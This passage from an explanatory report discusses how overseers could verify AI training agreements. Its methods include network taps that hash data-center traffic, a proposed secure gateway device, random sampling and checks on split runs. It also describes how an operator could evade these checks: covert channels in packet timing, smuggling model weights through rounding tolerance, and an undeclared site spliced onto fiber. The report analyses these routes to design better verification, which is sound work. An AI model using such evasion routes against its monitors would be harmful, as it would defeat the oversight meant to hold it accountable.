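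The proposal has a bigger gap for smaller models. At its assumed 8 bytes per parameter, the reference run's model would need 8 TB of memory and would fit in a single pod. The developer could then put one replica in each pod and train with DiLoCo. Random routing would be much less of an obstacle, because every replica needs the same averaged update and no message has to reach a particular pod. A 4-bit update would be 0.5 TB and take a little over an hour to send through the cap, so a run that synchronized every hour or two might lose little speed. Lucid Computing writes that the cap and the router would still prevent efficient training across pods, but it gives no calculation for this case. Its estimate covers only models too large for one pod, and the reference run would exceed California's threshold with a model that fits in one.

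The design would also place heavy demands on operators. Pods could only run inference, so a model would need a separate system outside the pod to search the web or run code.

### Fingerprints of everything that crosses the boundary

Caps limit only the volume of traffic, but a network tap can also preserve evidence of the content without revealing it to the overseer. The tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody can calculate the data from the hash, although someone could guess a very short message and check whether its hash matches.

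In nacicankaya's basic procedure, the operator declares what its chips are doing, and taps record a hash and a timestamp for all traffic entering or leaving the data center. The overseer later checks whether the declared work accounts for that traffic. The idea is that a secret job needs instructions from outside and has to send its results out, so monitoring the boundary could in principle be enough.

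A dishonest operator could hide messages in details that the hashes do not cover, such as the exact timing of packets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a "Secure Gateway Device" to close off these routes. It would work as follows:

1. The operator and the overseer generate random numbers together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
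2. When a packet arrives, the device overwrites the parts of the header that could hide a message. For example, it replaces port numbers with the shared random numbers and sets padding to zero.
3. It holds the packet for a moment and releases it on a fixed schedule.
4. It computes a hash of the contents of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the overseer. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
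5. The operator stores the original data.
6. Later, the overseer chooses some of the hashes. The operator takes the matching data to a secure facility, which recomputes the hashes and repeats the computation to check that the declared model really produces these outputs.

The overseer can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If 0.1 percent are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

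The equipment is cheap compared with a data center. nacicankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 GPUs exchanges about 600 Gbps with the outside world when it serves a chatbot at full capacity. Taps for 100 times that traffic would need about $885,000 in parts, or 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that xAI's Colossus 1 cost. That figure excludes the guards, cameras and inspections that would prevent the operator from bypassing the taps. Financial regulators already rely on similar devices, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of them to record and timestamp trading traffic.

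Storage would probably cost more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 GPUs would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, which would take about 22.5 million euros' worth of hard drives. This worst case assumes the operator stores every token uncompressed, along with all the data wrapped around it.

An operator could still get some data past the device. When the facility repeats a computation, small rounding differences between chips can change the output slightly, so the facility has to tolerate some deviation. An operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs serving users at full speed, that adds up to 40 Mbps, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. But this is only a fiftieth of the bandwidth the reference run would need with 4-bit DiLoCo, and the chips would have to be serving users instead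 of training. Software that makes inference exactly repeatable could remove most of this hidden capacity, and Cankaya and colleagues report that some inference systems are already repeatable when the hardware and settings stay the same.

Nobody has built the device yet. The design assumes a guarded building with no other way for data to leave, and it focuses on inference traffic, which is mostly text.

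### When a split run is allowed

An agreement might permit some large training runs, and a developer might want to split one across sites. Heavy traffic between the sites would then be legal, and the overseer would have to check that all of it belongs to the approved run.

An interconnect limit can't do that. The reference run sends 100 GB per second each way, 100,000 times the alert level in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, so the overseer would have to lift the limit on that link, though it could keep the limit everywhere else. The two sites would then form one large pod, and the number of chips and the time the link stays open would give a rough upper bound on the joint run's compute. At 30 percent of peak speed, the reference run's 63,000 H100s would take about 61 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If that much compute were the maximum allowed, the overseer could close the link after two months.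 A developer that used its chips more efficiently would reach 10^26 FLOP sooner, so the overseer would need to leave some margin.

The pods in Lucid Computing's design can only do inference, so they could not take part in a training run split across data centers. A developer would have to train at separate sites, under some other form of monitoring.

Hashing the traffic would be feasible. The taps that nacicankaya priced at $885,000 could handle 60 Tbps, far more than the reference run's 1.6 Tbps in both directions combined. Storing the data is harder. Each site sends 860 petabytes in 100 days, and drives to hold that much would cost about 15 million euros at the price Cankaya and colleagues use, which is affordable for a run of this size. In Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, the drives would cost about 8.5 billion euros at each of the 23 sites, which is not realistic.

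The operator could try to save storage by recomputing old gradients when the overseer asks for them. But a hash matches only if every bit is the same, and large training runs are hard to repeat that exactly.

nacicankaya proposes random samples instead, for traffic between groups of chips inside a data center. Splitters on every fiber would lead to an optical selector, which connects one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a recorder. The operator would label each transfer with the job, the training step and the layer. To check a sample, the overseer would have part of the training repeated from a saved copy of the model and compare the gradients, allowing for small differences. The estimated cost is $25,000 for every 256 GPUs, or 0.2 percent of the price of those GPUs and their share of the building.

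The same method should be easier to use between sites, because far less data crosses there. A sample of 0.01 percent of the reference run's traffic is 10 MB per second in each direction, or less than 1 TB a day. If a developer used 1 percent of the traffic for a second, undeclared run, 300 independent samples would have a 95 percent chance of including some of that run's traffic. Sampling would reveal the run only if the overseer could tell approved gradients from others, and methods for verifying training are less mature than those for inference.

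Nobody can guard hundreds of kilometers of fiber between the sites, so a developer could connect a third, undeclared site along the route. To rule this out, the overseer could require the operator to account for everything that enters or leaves each site. For a permitted run, the hashes of the data leaving one site would have to match those of the data arriving at the other. A hidden site might still copy the gradients as they passed, but if it added its own, the hashes would no longer match. The gateways would have to hash the data before encryption and after decryption, and both would have to divide it into the same pieces. The same check would work when a developer sends a finished model to another site.

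Low-communication training would make these checks much cheaper. With 4-bit DiLoCo, each site of the reference run sends about 2,200 TB in 100 days, which fits on 80 hard drives costing about 40,000 euros in total. The operator could store all of this traffic, so the overseer would not have to rely on samples. An agreement could require low-communication methods for split runs, if developers accepted the risk of a slightly worse model.

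### Place in a wider verification system

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an overseer must confirm that declared models were developed as the operator claims and have the required properties, such as having passed a safety test. It must also confirm that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Baker and colleagues would use network taps to check the declared work and to search for undeclared work in known data centers, but taps cannot find hidden chips.

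They describe six largely independent layers of verification, including taps. The other five are security features inside the chips, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They hope each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, so that an operator would have to evade several at once.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious about taps than nacicankaya, partly because they have a more demanding use in mind. Their strongest version would record samples of the data passing between individual chips, including the programs the chips run, and would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. Taps farther out are easier to install but capture less of the traffic, so they expect these taps to support other checks, such as repeating parts of a computation, more than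 to provide a guarantee of their own. That applies even more to taps at the edge of a site. Working out from recorded traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared program is, in their words, "an unsolved problem".

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a similar division of labor. Simple verification hardware would sit inside each data center, and a separate data center that both sides have inspected would analyze confidential evidence without revealing it. They judge that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort.

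Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across many sites will work almost as well as training in one place. Overseers would then have to monitor small data centers as well as large ones, which favors equipment that is cheap and quick to install, such as taps at the boundary. nacicankaya estimates that sampling the traffic inside all the world's AI data centers would take about 390,000 optical selectors, while manufacturers made only about 10,000 in 2023. Boundary taps for inference sites need no selectors, so nacicankaya would install them first and add internal taps over several years.
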